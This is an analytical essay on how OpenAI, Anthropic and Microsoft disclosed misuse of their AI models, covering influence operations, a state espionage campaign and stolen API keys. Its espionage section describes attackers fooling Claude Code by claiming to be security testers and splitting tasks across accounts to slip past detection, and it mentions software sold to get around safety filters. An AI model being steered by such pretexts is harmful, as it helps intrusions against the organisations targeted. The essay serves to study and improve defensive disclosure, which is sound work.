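Antoniuk reported that OpenAI had not identified any of the publications that ran the Iranian articles. But on the day the report appeared, NPR named two of them, the progressive American site Daily Kos and Middle East Monitor, which is based in Britain. NBC News counted at least 21 articles by four of the fake authors in Middle East Monitor. Reporters could evidently work out the outlets from what OpenAI had published.

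Leaving out the outlets' names spared them some embarrassment, but someone who had read an article by an invented journalist could not learn that the journalist was invented from a report that mentioned "roughly a dozen" outlets. Naming the outlets would have been fair if OpenAI had first asked each one for a response, as a newspaper would.

There is no sign that OpenAI warned the editors before it published its report on 8 October. The operation's latest article appeared that month, so at least one outlet was still running its work in the week before the report. An editor whom OpenAI had warned would probably not have accepted the article. The operators could have pitched it before their accounts were closed, so its date does not prove that OpenAI waited until October to ban them. The date does suggest that banning the accounts without telling the editors left the fake journalists free to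 carry on.

Middle East Monitor did not answer NPR's questions but took down the author pages. Daily Kos replied that the persona had posted in its community section, where anyone can sign up and post without prior staff review. The section's rules forbid pretending to be someone else, but the posts were still up when NPR's story ran.

Editors were also the easiest of the deceived people to reach, because OpenAI had the pitch emails that the Iranians drafted and outlets publish their contact details. If OpenAI feared that an editor would confront the fake author, it could have sent the warning on the day it banned the accounts. Social media companies already tell one another about a network before they remove it. A similar message to a dozen editors would have taken little work, and the replies could have helped, because the outlets had the authors' email addresses and, if they had paid for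 the articles, payment details.

The schools would have been harder to warn directly. OpenAI knew from the operators' reports that they had written to schools in Lima, but it may not have known which ones, and a school may well ignore an unexpected warning from an American company. The education authority was the right body to tell because it could have sent a correction to every school in the region, including those that had followed the instructions and never discovered that they were false.

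### The tip about the Central African Republic

In September, Anthropic described a Russian-run operation in the Central African Republic that centred on a radio station. The tip came from All Eyes on Wagner, a project of the research group INPACT.

In July 2026 INPACT had published its own findings about the country. Lautman recounts that its researchers had found invoices for ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions tied to a man who coordinated Politology's activities there. INPACT had evidence of who employed him but could only guess what he typed, whereas an AI company usually sees what a user types and has to guess who employs them. Combining the two kinds of evidence gives a much better attribution than either alone, so AI companies have good reason to give outside researchers a way to reach their investigators.

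But an outside source also publishes on its own timetable. When INPACT published, Politology learned that researchers had its invoices and that both companies would probably be looking for the accounts. Anthropic's report came out about two months later. If Anthropic had not finished mapping the accounts in July, it would have had to choose between banning those it had found and watching the rest disappear. Companies that accept tips can't demand silence from a group whose purpose is to expose Russian operations, but they should ask when the source means to publish and agree on a date if they can.

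INPACT could not determine whether the ChatGPT accounts on the invoices were connected to Dark Clark, but OpenAI could compare the invoices with its billing records. A match would have made the possible link to Politology a strong one. In October, OpenAI still described the link as only possible. The records may not have matched, OpenAI may not have checked them, or it may have chosen not to publish the result. Publishing it would have revealed little about OpenAI's detection methods, since the invoices were already public.

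## Influence campaigns by a French firm and by Chinese accounts, 2026

The Russian and Iranian campaigns that OpenAI exposed in October got their material into real newspapers. Most influence operations never get that far, and a company that finds a failed one has to decide whether to tell the public. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each published such a case. Anthropic named a French advertising firm as the operator of about 70 fake news sites that hardly anybody read. OpenAI described accounts, probably Chinese, that posted against AI data centres. The posts attracted little attention, and most Americans already opposed having a data centre nearby.

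### Seventy newsrooms without readers

According to Anthropic, a single Claude account supplied the articles for all 70 sites. Each site posed as an independent local newsroom with its own invented reporters and had a matching account on X. More than 250 other X accounts, many with AI-generated faces, promoted the articles. The operators created most of those accounts in June and July 2025, around the time they registered the sites' domains.

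The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, roughly 127 per site. Claude wrote some from scratch and rewrote others from the work of real journalists. Sometimes it slanted the same story in opposite directions for different audiences, or added politics to apolitical stories. The operators mainly targeted the United States, Brazil, France and the Democratic Republic of Congo. Anthropic saw little engagement from real people and put the network in Category Two of the Breakout Scale, since the articles appeared on the sites and on X but spread no further.

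Anthropic said it had stopped the operation early, before it could build an audience, but the dates suggest that it did not act very early. The first warning sign it mentions came on 11 September 2025, when several of the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. Anthropic's report covers activity that it shut down between December 2025 and August 2026, so the network had at least several months to find readers. It probably failed to build an audience because few people wanted to read rewritten news on sites they had never heard of.

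### The evidence against LKM Company

Anthropic traced the operation to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency based in France. Anthropic explained well why the 70 sites belonged together. They shared hosting behind one deployment (a single installation of the software that runs a website), and the deployment's identifier tied them to one account.

Anthropic did not explain what tied that account to LKM. The operators registered the domains from France, which fits a French agency but also many other people. Anthropic gave more detail about some of the other operators it named in the same report. It linked Iranian propagandists to their institutions partly through branded footers on their documents, and an outside group confirmed who was running the Russian operation in the Central African Republic.

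Anthropic may well have billing records or a company email address that settle whether the French firm was responsible. If so, it could have mentioned them without helping anyone evade detection, since every paying customer knows that Anthropic has their billing details. This evidence matters because the owner of an account is not always the person using it. A hacker used stolen API keys to attack European political parties, for example, and an agency might lend its account to a freelancer or a client. Anthropic banned the organisation as well as the account, so it evidently thought the firm itself was responsible.

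Anthropic published no reply from LKM and did not say whether it had asked for one. Asking would have been safe because the accounts were already closed, and LKM might have admitted the work, denied it or blamed a customer.

Anthropic also could not confirm who paid for the articles, and it found no evidence that any government had directed the work. It saw signs that one or more customers had a stake in the conflict between Congo and Rwanda. The sites' 318 articles about Congo typically favoured the Congolese government, and most of the fake accounts that followed the network in its first weeks had ties to the country. But those articles made up less than 4 per cent of the total.

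Anthropic wrote that the network changed its politics to suit whoever was paying, which is hard to establish without knowing who paid. The articles' design suggests another possible business. Each had to contain three or four links to other pages on the same site to raise its search ranking, and an advertising agency can make money from well-ranked sites whatever their politics. Given the fake commenters and slanted stories, the network probably sold political influence too. But "influence for hire" is Anthropic's interpretation, and Anthropic should have said how confident it was.

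Some newspapers dropped the caveats. In the Mexican newspaper Excélsior, the headline of *Anthropic revela el uso de Claude en espionaje y fabricación de armas* (Rojas, 2026) also described China and France as "involved", which a reader would take to mean the French state. In Brazil, less than a week before the vote, *Manipulação política antes das eleições?* (Batista, 2026) asked in its headline whether this was political manipulation before the elections. Anthropic had listed Brazil among the targets but had found few real readers anywhere. More Brazilians may have heard the suspicion of manipulation than read the campaign's articles.

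AI developers still have good reason to name a firm that sells deception, even if nobody fell for it. A ban from Claude does little to stop such a firm, because it can give the same instructions to another model and find another customer. If the firm is named, other developers can check their own customer lists for it. Anthropic could have told those developers privately, but only publication warns possible clients and gives journalists something to investigate. An accusation made for those reasons needs enough evidence for outsiders to judge it.

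### When the readers are machines

Counting human readers may also underestimate what such sites can do. Le Courrier de France's *Ce réseau russe publie des milliers d'articles que presque personne ne lit* (2026) reports that a French state service mapped 193 pro-Russian sites with almost no human audience. The article opens with a German-language site that published 1,687 articles in one day in June 2023. Software, including search engines and chatbots that search the web, is a more plausible audience for that volume than human subscribers.

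Chatbots do repeat this kind of material. In *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index, which rates the risk of disinformation on news sites, tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and the French model Mistral Large on subjects that mainstream news barely covers. Each model gave 128 answers on contested topics, and 70 per cent of Claude's and 71 per cent of Mistral's repeated contested or false claims from sites that the Kremlin directs or that take its side. The Index was looking for the models' weak spots, so the figures are a poor guide to how they answer ordinary questions. The test did not involve LKM's sites.

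But LKM's articles were also built to rank well in searches, and some covered places that the international press neglects. The list of domains may therefore be the most useful part of Anthropic's disclosure, because search engines and AI companies can use it to exclude the sites. The Global Disinformation Index proposed such an exclusion list for sites tied to hostile states. Anthropic published a sample of LKM's domains with their X accounts and said the full list was available separately.

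### The posts against data centres

OpenAI published its report on the Chinese accounts on 10 June 2026. The report described two groups of users who wrote their prompts in simplified Chinese and reached ChatGPT through VPNs. OpenAI called one group "Data Center Bandwagon" and thought its members probably worked for a private Chinese technology company whose clients included provincial governments.

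These users had ChatGPT write short comments and draw comic strips claiming that AI was driving up household electricity bills, then posted them on X while posing as ordinary Americans. Some of the comics drew on a regional newspaper's reporting about an auction in which a grid operator pays for generating capacity, and the accounts posted these comics with links to real news stories. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI says China ran a covert campaign* (2026), this went on from late 2025 to early 2026. The users also asked ChatGPT for insults aimed at Li Ying, a Chinese dissident, but it refused to write them.

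OpenAI called the other group "Tech and Tariffs". It produced cartoons of President Trump and comments attacking American trade policy, and asked for images that left out China's leader, Xi Jinping. OpenAI linked it to X accounts that falsely claimed their ChatGPT data had been compromised.

OpenAI put the tariff campaign in Category One, the lowest on the Breakout Scale, and said most of the posts had drawn little or no visible engagement. It found no evidence that the data-centre posts had spread meaningfully beyond the operators' own activity. NPR's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (Brumfiel, 2026) quotes OpenAI's Ben Nimmo, who told reporters that the Chinese operators had interfered in an existing debate. "We didn't see any signs that they succeeded," he said.

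That assessment is unusually frank, but OpenAI did not say how many accounts it had banned, how many posts it had found or how many people had seen them. Meta's practice of publishing follower counts is more useful, because "little engagement" could mean ten readers or several thousand.

Figures on how widely the comics were shared would have helped here because public opinion was changing quickly. Masley (2026), in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, cites polls by Heatmap, a climate news site. In August 2025 registered voters were evenly split on having a data centre built near them. By May 2026, 71 per cent were against and 21 per cent in favour. Almost nobody shared the Chinese accounts' comics, so they cannot account for a change of that size, but someone who knew only that the accounts were active between the two polls might suspect a connection.

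### OpenAI's stake in the debate

OpenAI's business depends on data centres, so it gains if people distrust the campaign against them. It was also a target of the X accounts it was investigating. TechSpot pointed out that a sceptic would expect such a company to portray opposition to data centres as a Chinese plot.

I don't think the evidence shows that OpenAI exaggerated the campaign's success, since it said repeatedly that the campaign had failed. It also called the debate over data centres legitimate. Its commercial interest is easier to see in its wording. OpenAI described AI infrastructure as "a foundation of US technological leadership", which is the language of lobbying. It also called the operators' claims about stolen ChatGPT data "entirely false", but never told readers whether their claim about electricity prices was true. TechSpot did, citing a Bloomberg analysis that found increases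 of up to 267 per cent in areas near data centres.

Giving these two campaigns their own report may have mattered more than the report's wording. A Category One campaign would have attracted little notice in one of OpenAI's older, longer reports. This time OpenAI stated in the title that Chinese operations were "targeting AI debates in the US".

OpenAI could have reduced the doubts by letting someone else check the findings, which would have been simple because the posts on X were public. Facebook and Twitter gave researchers material to study before they published it. OpenAI printed screenshots of some of the posts but no list of the accounts, so outsiders could not easily measure the campaign.

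### Genuine opponents under suspicion

OpenAI published its findings during a heated public argument over whether China was behind the opposition to American data centres. On 18 May the Bitcoin Policy Institute (2026), an advocacy group, published a report accusing Chinese state media and foreign billionaires of backing a campaign against American AI. That month Kevin O'Leary, a television personality investing in an enormous data centre in Utah, accused two local organisations of working for the Chinese government. In early June the chairman of the House energy committee asked the FBI's director and two presidential advisers for a briefing on Chinese influence. Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) appeared five days before OpenAI's report. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says China-Linked Accounts Fuel US Data Center Pushback* (2026) noted that OpenAI was repeating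 what others in the industry had been saying.

The critics Axios quoted said the industry was using China as a bogeyman to distract from real local opposition. Richards (2026), in *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims*, argued more generally that dissent becomes easier to dismiss once somebody has tied it to foreign influence. Richards was criticising the threat intelligence company Alethea, not OpenAI. Alethea had tracked pro-Kremlin accounts and Chinese state media, and Richards found that most of its examples were accurate American journalism that foreigners had translated or reposted. The criticism fits OpenAI's case quite well, since the comics about power prices drew on a real newspaper story.

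One example of the harm comes from Utah, where O'Leary claimed that millions of dollars had flowed from the Chinese Communist Party and named current and former staff of the two organisations. Brumfiel checked the tax documents of one of them, Alliance for a Better Utah, and found revenue of around $200,000 in 2024, about the same as in previous years. O'Leary later said he had no evidence and now faces a defamation lawsuit, according to Richards. He made the accusation before OpenAI published anything, so OpenAI did not cause it. But OpenAI knew, or should have known, that people were already making such accusations against real campaigners.

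OpenAI made its usual argument that exposure helps others to spot such campaigns, but it also saw a pattern worth recording. In 2022 fake pro-Chinese accounts attacked Lynas, an Australian mining company planning a rare-earths plant in Texas, and later two of its North American competitors. Beijing considers both rare earths and AI strategic industries. If the same thing is starting to happen to AI companies, a small early case gives investigators something to compare the next one with.

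The Bitcoin Policy Institute went further, arguing that honest conversations about AI safety and data centres require filtering out foreign influence. Williamson's *We can't let data centre fears become a national security vulnerability* used OpenAI's findings to warn Australians that foreign actors might exploit their own debate, which it accepts is legitimate. Even Masley, who considers China's effect negligible, says that a billionaire aligned with the party funds some fringe American groups that, with the help of angry locals, have blocked data centres in one or two places.

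The public has an interest in knowing that some of the supposed Americans in an online argument were working for a Chinese contractor. Filtering out the contractor's claims is a worse idea, because a claim about electricity prices is no less true when a contractor repeats it, and people can't easily discount the fake accounts' posts without also discounting identical posts by real people. If OpenAI had found no link between these accounts and any American campaign group, it could have prevented much of the misuse of its disclosure by adding a sentence that said so.

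### Perception hacking

Perception hacking means seeming more powerful than one is, and it works because people cannot see how large a covert campaign is. If they believe that foreign agents are everywhere, they may start to doubt strangers who disagree with them, or the result of an election, without ever having seen a foreign agent's post. Operators can have this effect through reputation alone, and a company that exposes them can help build that reputation.

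Some headlines helped the operators of the data-centre campaign by overstating its effect. Two examples are *OpenAI Claims Fake Social Media Accounts Make Americans Hate Data Centers* (Sharp, 2026) and *Fake Chinese Accounts Are Reportedly Poisoning Americans' Stance On Data Centers* (Hawkins, 2026). OpenAI had not claimed that the campaign changed Americans' views. Far more Americans probably saw headlines like these than saw the comics.

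Other outlets made the campaigns' limited effect clearer. The Next Web's *OpenAI says China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to fuel opposition* (2026) put the campaign's limited reach directly below its headline, and Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026) explained that the campaigns did not appear to have worked. WIRED's *China Didn't Make People Hate Data Centers* made the point in its headline. The same findings can lead to quite different stories, and a company has some control over which ones it gets. It can put the failure in its report's title, give the number of views in the first paragraph, and stop giving failed campaigns catchy names.

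Anthropic's case has a commercial version of the problem. An agency that sells influence would want potential customers to hear that it ran 70 sites in 20 languages across "six continents", as Anthropic's heading described the operation. Anthropic also reported that almost nobody visited the sites, but those customers may not read that far.

### Experiments on warnings

In 2020 Jack Nassetta and Kimberly Gross showed people a video of election misinformation from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, with and without a label saying who funded RT. The label could counteract the video's effect, but only when it was too prominent to miss. A year later Jason Ross Arnold, Amanda Reckendorf and Amanda Wintersieck attached alerts identifying a Russian source to political memes from accounts under false names. The alerts made people less likely to believe the memes or pass them on. The second study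 is closer to the comics about power bills, because its accounts also hid who they were.

Warnings can also make people doubt things that are true. Emma Hoes and colleagues published experiments in 2024 with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Some participants saw fact-checks, others saw tips for spotting falsehoods, and others saw news coverage about misinformation. All three made people less likely to believe false statements, but also less likely to believe true ones. The result for news coverage is the most worrying for companies that publish threat reports, because most of the public learns about those reports from the news.

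These studies apply only partly to real reports. A label appears beside a post while someone is reading it, but OpenAI's report came out months after the posts. Most of its readers had never seen them, so it could do little to correct beliefs the campaign had created. Any effect it had would mainly have been on what readers thought of other people who oppose data centres, but the experiments on labels and alerts measured reactions to the content rather than to other citizens. Showing people a label or alert once in a survey also doesn't reveal how they would respond to reading a new report of foreign interference every few weeks.

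Researchers could test this directly and cheaply by showing one group OpenAI's summary, another group one of the alarming headlines and a third group nothing, then asking all of them how much they trust a real campaigner from a town with a planned data centre. A company could run the same test on a draft and change the wording before publishing.

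## Anthropic's report on a Chinese espionage campaign, 2025

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic announced that hackers working for the Chinese government had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a handful of them. It called the group GTG-1002, after "Generative Threat Group", its label for people it catches abusing AI. Anthropic left the indicators of compromise out of its report, and security specialists complained that they could neither use the report nor check it without them. By September 2026 Anthropic was publishing indicators for several cases.

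### Ten days in September

According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the hackers' targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The hackers built a program that gave Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, a long series of small jobs, such as scanning a network or trying a stolen password. They told Claude they worked for a security firm and were testing defences. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, and Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work.

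Logan Graham, who runs the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, gave more of the timeline in sworn testimony that December, recorded in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). An automated system detected the campaign in mid-September, within two weeks of the first attack Anthropic could confirm, and staff began investigating immediately. Over the next ten days they closed accounts as they found them, contacted the authorities and notified affected organisations "as appropriate". Anthropic published its account about seven weeks later.

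Notifying the victims was probably the most urgent step, because closing the hackers' Claude accounts did not remove them from networks they had already entered. In one theft, Claude created an extra user account in the victim's database so that the hackers could get back in. Anthropic also found signs that the group had passed its access to other teams for longer-term spying, and those teams may not have needed Claude. Only the victims could shut out the hackers and these other teams, and some victims may not have known about the break-in until Anthropic told them.

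Organisations that had repelled the hackers needed a warning too. Claude had mapped hundreds of services on various targets' networks and kept orderly notes, which the hackers could keep using with other tools. Anthropic did not say whether the organisations it called "affected" included those that had fought off the hackers. Telling all 30 targets would have taken little more work than telling a handful.

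Anthropic has also been vague about which authorities it contacted. At the hearing, a congressman asked what the Department of Homeland Security and its cybersecurity agency, CISA, could see of such incidents, and Graham said he was not familiar with that. He studies models and doesn't run investigations, so his answer doesn't mean that nobody told them. But Anthropic could easily have named the agencies by then, three months after the bans.

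### Closing accounts one at a time

Unlike Facebook, Anthropic did not wait until it could remove the whole network at once, and the speed of the attacks is a good reason not to wait. In the examples Anthropic published, Claude took one to four hours to find a weakness and get into a system, then two to six hours to copy and sort a database. The human operator spent less than half an hour on both. An attacker whose account was left open for observation could therefore have broken into a system and stolen a database within a day.

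The FBI was able to watch the Hive ransomware gang for months because it could give victims the keys to their files, but there is no similar way to undo the theft of a government agency's secrets.

But closing accounts one at a time had drawbacks. The hackers had spread the work over many accounts, with each used for a fragment that looked harmless by itself. Their program stored its progress between sessions, so they could probably resume the work from a new account after Anthropic closed one. The first ban also alerted them that Anthropic had noticed something, while its investigators were still looking for the other accounts. Anthropic hasn't said how many accounts it closed or whether the group opened new ones.

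The hackers could also have moved to another company's model, so other AI developers would have needed Anthropic's technical indicators on the day of the first ban. Graham testified that Anthropic had shared these with other developers, but he did not say when.

Anthropic may have been able to do both by leaving the accounts open but blocking the requests that would actually break into something. Claude had already been giving the hackers passwords that didn't work and "discoveries" that turned out to be public information, so they might have put a few more failures down to the same cause, giving investigators several extra days. The risk is that a company mistakes a genuine security tester, or a customer whose account has been stolen, for an attacker and secretly sabotages their work. Without a tested way to block requests selectively, immediate bans were the better choice.

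### What the critics wanted

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, pointed out that Anthropic had published no indicators and had described only ready-made tools that security software could already detect. "In terms of actionable intelligence, there's nothing in the report," he wrote, as quoted in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) reported that he suspected Anthropic had left the indicators out to avoid challenges to its claims. Daniel Card, another researcher, called the announcement "marketing guff". BleepingComputer asked Anthropic for technical information and got no answer.

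A security specialist who writes as djnn said that threat reports normally include indicators so that others can look for the same attack on their own networks. The Stack, which quoted djnn, contrasted Anthropic's report with one the security firm Volexity published in October. Volexity's report also described a group with suspected links to China that used AI, and it included indicators.

Others focused more on whether Anthropic's account was true. Toby Murray, a computer security researcher at the University of Melbourne, objected that Anthropic had given no hard evidence of which tasks Claude performed or how closely people supervised it. Dan Tentler, who runs the security company Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he refused to believe attackers could get results from these models that nobody else could (*Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous*,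 2025). Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but wanted prompts, code samples and examples of failure.

If security software already catches the hackers' tools, as Beaumont says, a list of those tools would not have helped defenders much, which weakens part of his objection. The missing internet addresses matter more, because any organisation can search its old records for contact with them. Anthropic knew which organisations the group had attacked through Claude, but a state espionage group presumably has other tools and other targets, and only a public list can reach victims that nobody knows about.

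Some items on Easterly's list would have been safer to publish than others. The prompts that fooled Claude would have helped other hackers, at least until Anthropic fixed the weakness. Anthropic said that Claude "frequently overstated findings", and a rough failure rate would have helped defenders judge how worried to be without helping hackers. It might also have discouraged some imitators.

### Reasons for keeping indicators private

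Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the company had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. About publishing them, he said "it's just not something that we wanted to share with the general public", which describes Anthropic's preference but not the reason for it.

In SC Media's *Anthropic's AI disclosure*, Mike Bell, founder of the security company Suzu Labs, suggested that Anthropic might have waited two months to publish because it was working with victims or the police, building defences, or making sure that the attack was over. Similar arguments could apply to leaving out the indicators, but they don't all justify the same omissions.

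Protecting victims is a reason to remove some indicators. Hackers sometimes register domains that imitate the victim's name, or run an attack from a server they have taken over, and publishing the domain or the server's address could identify a victim. The address of a server the hackers rented usually doesn't.

A live investigation is a better reason for withholding the list. If officials were watching the group's servers in November, publishing it would have made the group abandon them. But Anthropic could have published the list once the investigation ended, or promised to.

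Anthropic also had its own detection methods to protect. Graham said that the hackers disguised their location by reaching Claude through a network they controlled. If Anthropic was using that network's addresses to recognise the hackers' new accounts, publishing them would have given up this advantage. Such networks also often run through hijacked home routers, so a public list might have led companies to block innocent people. These arguments apply less well to the addresses of the servers from which the hackers attacked their targets.

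Anthropic did reveal one detail that could help hackers avoid detection. It said that the "sustained nature" of the attack had triggered its systems, which suggests that hackers might evade them by working in shorter bursts. Most professionals would have guessed that, so the disclosure probably did little harm, but it is odd that Anthropic published it while withholding a list of servers.

Private sharing can protect many organisations that never see the indicators, because security companies can build them into their products. Sharing depends on who has an agreement with the AI developer, though, and a chemical manufacturer or a foreign ministry is unlikely to have one. An American law gives some legal protection to companies that share such information, but at the time of the hearing it was due to expire on 30 January 2026.

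### Checking Anthropic's claims

Anthropic corrected its announcement the day after publishing it. It had originally written that Claude made "thousands of requests per second", when Claude had made thousands of requests in total at the peak, often several per second. Bell had already used the wrong figure to ask how the hackers had paid for so much computing and why nobody had noticed sooner, and an outsider could not have known that it was wrong.

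Other errors came from readers. CyberScoop reported in its opening paragraph that the hackers had breached at least 30 organisations, but Anthropic had said they targeted about 30. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) sent Anthropic a letter on 26 November. At the hearing that followed, one congressman described an attack on American organisations and another described an attempt to undermine the United States, but Graham's written testimony described the targets as "foreign governments and global companies". Anthropic could have prevented some of these errors, without identifying any victim, by publishing the exact number of breaches and the number of targets in each country.

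The evidence that the hackers worked for China was hard to check. Klein and Graham mentioned that the hackers kept office hours, stopped for lunch, took weekends off and observed a Chinese holiday. The holiday is decent evidence of where they were, and the hours fit anyone in that part of Asia, but none of this shows who employed them. According to Klein, the choice of targets fits Chinese intelligence, though only Anthropic and its partners know what the targets were. The most persuasive evidence was probably the overlap between the group's servers and those of earlier Chinese hackers. Outsiders could have tested that with even a short list of server addresses.

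Testifying under oath gave Anthropic a strong reason to be accurate, but members at the hearing did little to test its account. They asked about computer chip exports, immigration and the power supply in Texas. One asked why detection had taken two weeks, and nobody asked what tied the hackers to the Chinese government.

Anthropic could have got independent confirmation without publishing anything sensitive. Its partners already had the indicators, so it could have asked one of them to say publicly whether these matched known Chinese activity. Facebook similarly had outside researchers examine its evidence.

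### The change by September 2026

Anthropic's report of 10 September 2026 included indicators for at least five hacking cases. These covered the Russian espionage group, the affiliates of ShinyHunters, a seller of fake access to Claude, a criminal who attacked AI companies and the French-speaking hacker who targeted political parties. Depending on the case, Anthropic listed internet addresses, domains, Telegram groups or places where the thieves had stored data. It published the lists as images, which makes them harder to load into security software.

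Anthropic did not explain why it had changed its practice. The criticism may have contributed, since Beaumont had complained about missing indicators before. Anthropic still gave no indicators for the Chinese-speaking group that hunted for flaws in security products. It did reveal that two members were undergraduates in Hunan and that one had been an intern at the security company Sangfor and was seeking a job at another, QiAnXin. Those details make the attribution more believable, and someone who knows the students could probably identify them, but they don't help anyone find the group on a network.

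The Russian case was much easier to check than the Chinese one because other companies had written about it before Anthropic published its report. The security firm ReliaQuest described part of the campaign on 23 July, and Microsoft (2026) published a detailed account on 31 July. Microsoft attributed the campaign to part of Midnight Blizzard, a group that the American and British governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The hackers had tampered with hotel Wi-Fi systems so that guests who tried to get online saw fake software updates and sign-in pages.

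Microsoft and Anthropic described the same hotel Wi-Fi trick and method of stealing access to email accounts. Microsoft found malware posing as "Cloud Sync Service", and Anthropic listed malware named CloudSyncSvc. Tidy explanatory comments in the code led Microsoft to suspect that AI had written some of it, while Anthropic had watched the hackers use AI to build and run their tools. The two accounts rest on different evidence, but they are not fully independent, since Microsoft thanked Anthropic and OpenAI for their help.

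Microsoft published while the attacks were still going on, which looks like the opposite of Anthropic's approach in 2025. Much of the difference is explained by who the victims were. Anthropic had a list of about 30 targets and could contact each one. Nobody had a list of everyone who might use hotel Wi-Fi that summer, so a public warning was the only way to reach them. Microsoft's advice, to use a phone's connection where possible and ignore updates offered by a Wi-Fi sign-in page, was also simple enough for any traveller to follow.

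Publishing more detail did not stop exaggeration. Anthropic counted more than 20 organisations that appeared in the Russian group's planning, scouting or attacks. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* described a campaign that "hit" more than 20.

### How long an indicator lasts

The Russian group is a difficult case for publishing indicators, because its AI agents rebuilt any malware that security products detected. Anthropic concluded that a capable attacker could, "at least in theory", get around new detections faster than defenders could produce them, but it did not say how long a rebuild took.

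Microsoft published twelve indicators and the date it first saw each one. The table shows how old each indicator was when published.

| Type of indicator | Number | Days since Microsoft first saw each one |
|---|---|---|
| Domains | 4 | 8, 11, 15, 78 |
| Internet addresses | 6 | 15, 16, 30, 30, 94, 154 |
| File fingerprints | 2 | 21, 28 |

Half of the indicators were no more than three weeks old, perhaps because the hackers kept replacing their servers, or because the campaign was growing and needed more of them. The hackers had controlled the oldest address for about five months, so even this group didn't replace everything quickly. The table covers only the time before publication, when the hackers had less reason to think anyone knew about those servers.

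A file fingerprint is likely to stop being useful before other published details do. The hackers' control panel could produce new copies of their main spying program, with an option to scramble parts of the code, which would change the fingerprint. The panel could also send a new list of servers to every infected computer that was online, so blocking a published address would work only until the next update. The malware could stop Microsoft's security software from updating, so a new detection might never reach computers that the hackers already controlled.

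An outdated address can still help identify past victims. A company whose employee stayed at one of the hotels in July could search its records in September and find the connection, even if the hackers had abandoned the server weeks before. This works only if the company has kept its records. One of the searches Microsoft supplied looked back 30 days, which would have missed most of the period since the oldest address first appeared.

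Descriptions of how the hackers behave stay useful much longer. Another of Microsoft's searches looks for program files that appear within two minutes of a computer joining this kind of Wi-Fi network. It will flag some harmless downloads, but to escape it the hackers would have to change how they deliver their malware, not just rebuild it. Descriptions of the sign-in trick, in which the victim types a code supplied by the hackers into a genuine Microsoft page, have also stayed useful. Midnight Blizzard had used the trick since August 2024 and was still using it in July 2026, although Microsoft had warned the public about it. Companies that blocked this type of sign-in after the first warnings were still protected from it then.

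### What attackers do after a report

The best-known case of hackers reacting to publication is from 2013. That February the American security firm Mandiant exposed a hacking unit of the Chinese army, which it called APT1, and published more than 3,000 indicators. Mandiant admitted that it would probably lose much of its ability to watch the group. In May the New York Times reported, citing Mandiant, that the hackers had removed their tools from many victims' networks and gone quiet, then gradually returned from new servers. By then they were working at 60 to 70 per cent of their earlier level. Publication therefore disrupted them for about three months, which is a good result for a report, but hackers may recover faster now that they can ask AI agents to rebuild their tools and servers.

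The Russian group seems to have reacted much less to ReliaQuest's report. Eight days later, Microsoft was still describing the intrusions as ongoing. One of the domains on Microsoft's list first appeared on the day ReliaQuest published. The hackers may have been replacing a domain that ReliaQuest had exposed, but they could equally have planned the new one beforehand.

Police and companies have learned more about how criminals respond to server seizures. *Marked for Disruption* (2021) followed several malware operations targeted by such takedowns and found that their reactions varied, sometimes in ways nobody had documented before. It recommended monitoring the criminals before, during and after a takedown. It also supported sharing what investigators learn, while acknowledging that criminals could use this information to become harder to stop. Losing a server disrupts criminals more than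 publicity does, so these results are only a rough guide to the effects of publication.

Some hackers might even want the attention. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, suggested to CyberScoop that GTG-1002 had used an American model to be noticed and send a message to Washington. That is hard to reconcile with the group's efforts to hide its location and deceive Claude. Graham gave a simpler explanation, that the hackers used Claude because the best models were American.

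Even if individual indicators expire quickly, company reports seem to give useful warnings. *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (2026) checked whether public sources had contained warning signs before 54 attacks. A combination of five sources, including reports by leading security companies, covered all 54. Without the company reports, seven other sources together covered 38, and government cybersecurity agencies alone covered 21. The company reports mostly described attackers' methods and servers, and the attackers could not prevent their publication. But the study looked for warning signs in hindsight, so it doesn't show that anyone would have recognised them in time.

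When a company publishes also matters. *Investigating the Temporal Dynamics of Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2024) tracked when indicators appeared for six software flaws. In several cases, a few indicators came out at first, followed by a sudden burst and then a trickle. If that pattern is common, a company that publishes two months after an attack will often miss the period when defenders are looking hardest. Six flaws are too few to show that it is common, and the study did not measure how long the indicators worked.

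Anthropic could supply a better figure than any of these. It saw the Russian group's agents discover that a security product had detected their malware and then build a replacement, so it probably has records of how long each replacement took. Publishing the typical time would show defenders how quickly they need to act on a new indicator, without giving the hackers any new information.

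## Microsoft's lawsuit against sellers of stolen AI access, 2024–2025

Anthropic and OpenAI usually decide for themselves when to disclose misuse they find. In December 2024 Microsoft instead sued ten unidentified people over the misuse of its AI image tools, and a judge kept the lawsuit secret for three weeks. Microsoft says members of the group began informing on one another after the lawsuit became public.

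### From a stolen key to a sealed complaint

According to an account Microsoft gave in May 2025, its security staff noticed in July 2024 that somebody was using a customer's API key to make sexualised pictures of celebrities. They revoked the key and then found more stolen keys on an anonymous message board. The keys belonged to customers of Azure OpenAI, a cloud service through which businesses use OpenAI's models. A group that Microsoft calls Storm-2139 was selling access with these keys, along with software that helped buyers get around the safety filters. The group's users made thousands of images that broke Microsoft's rules.

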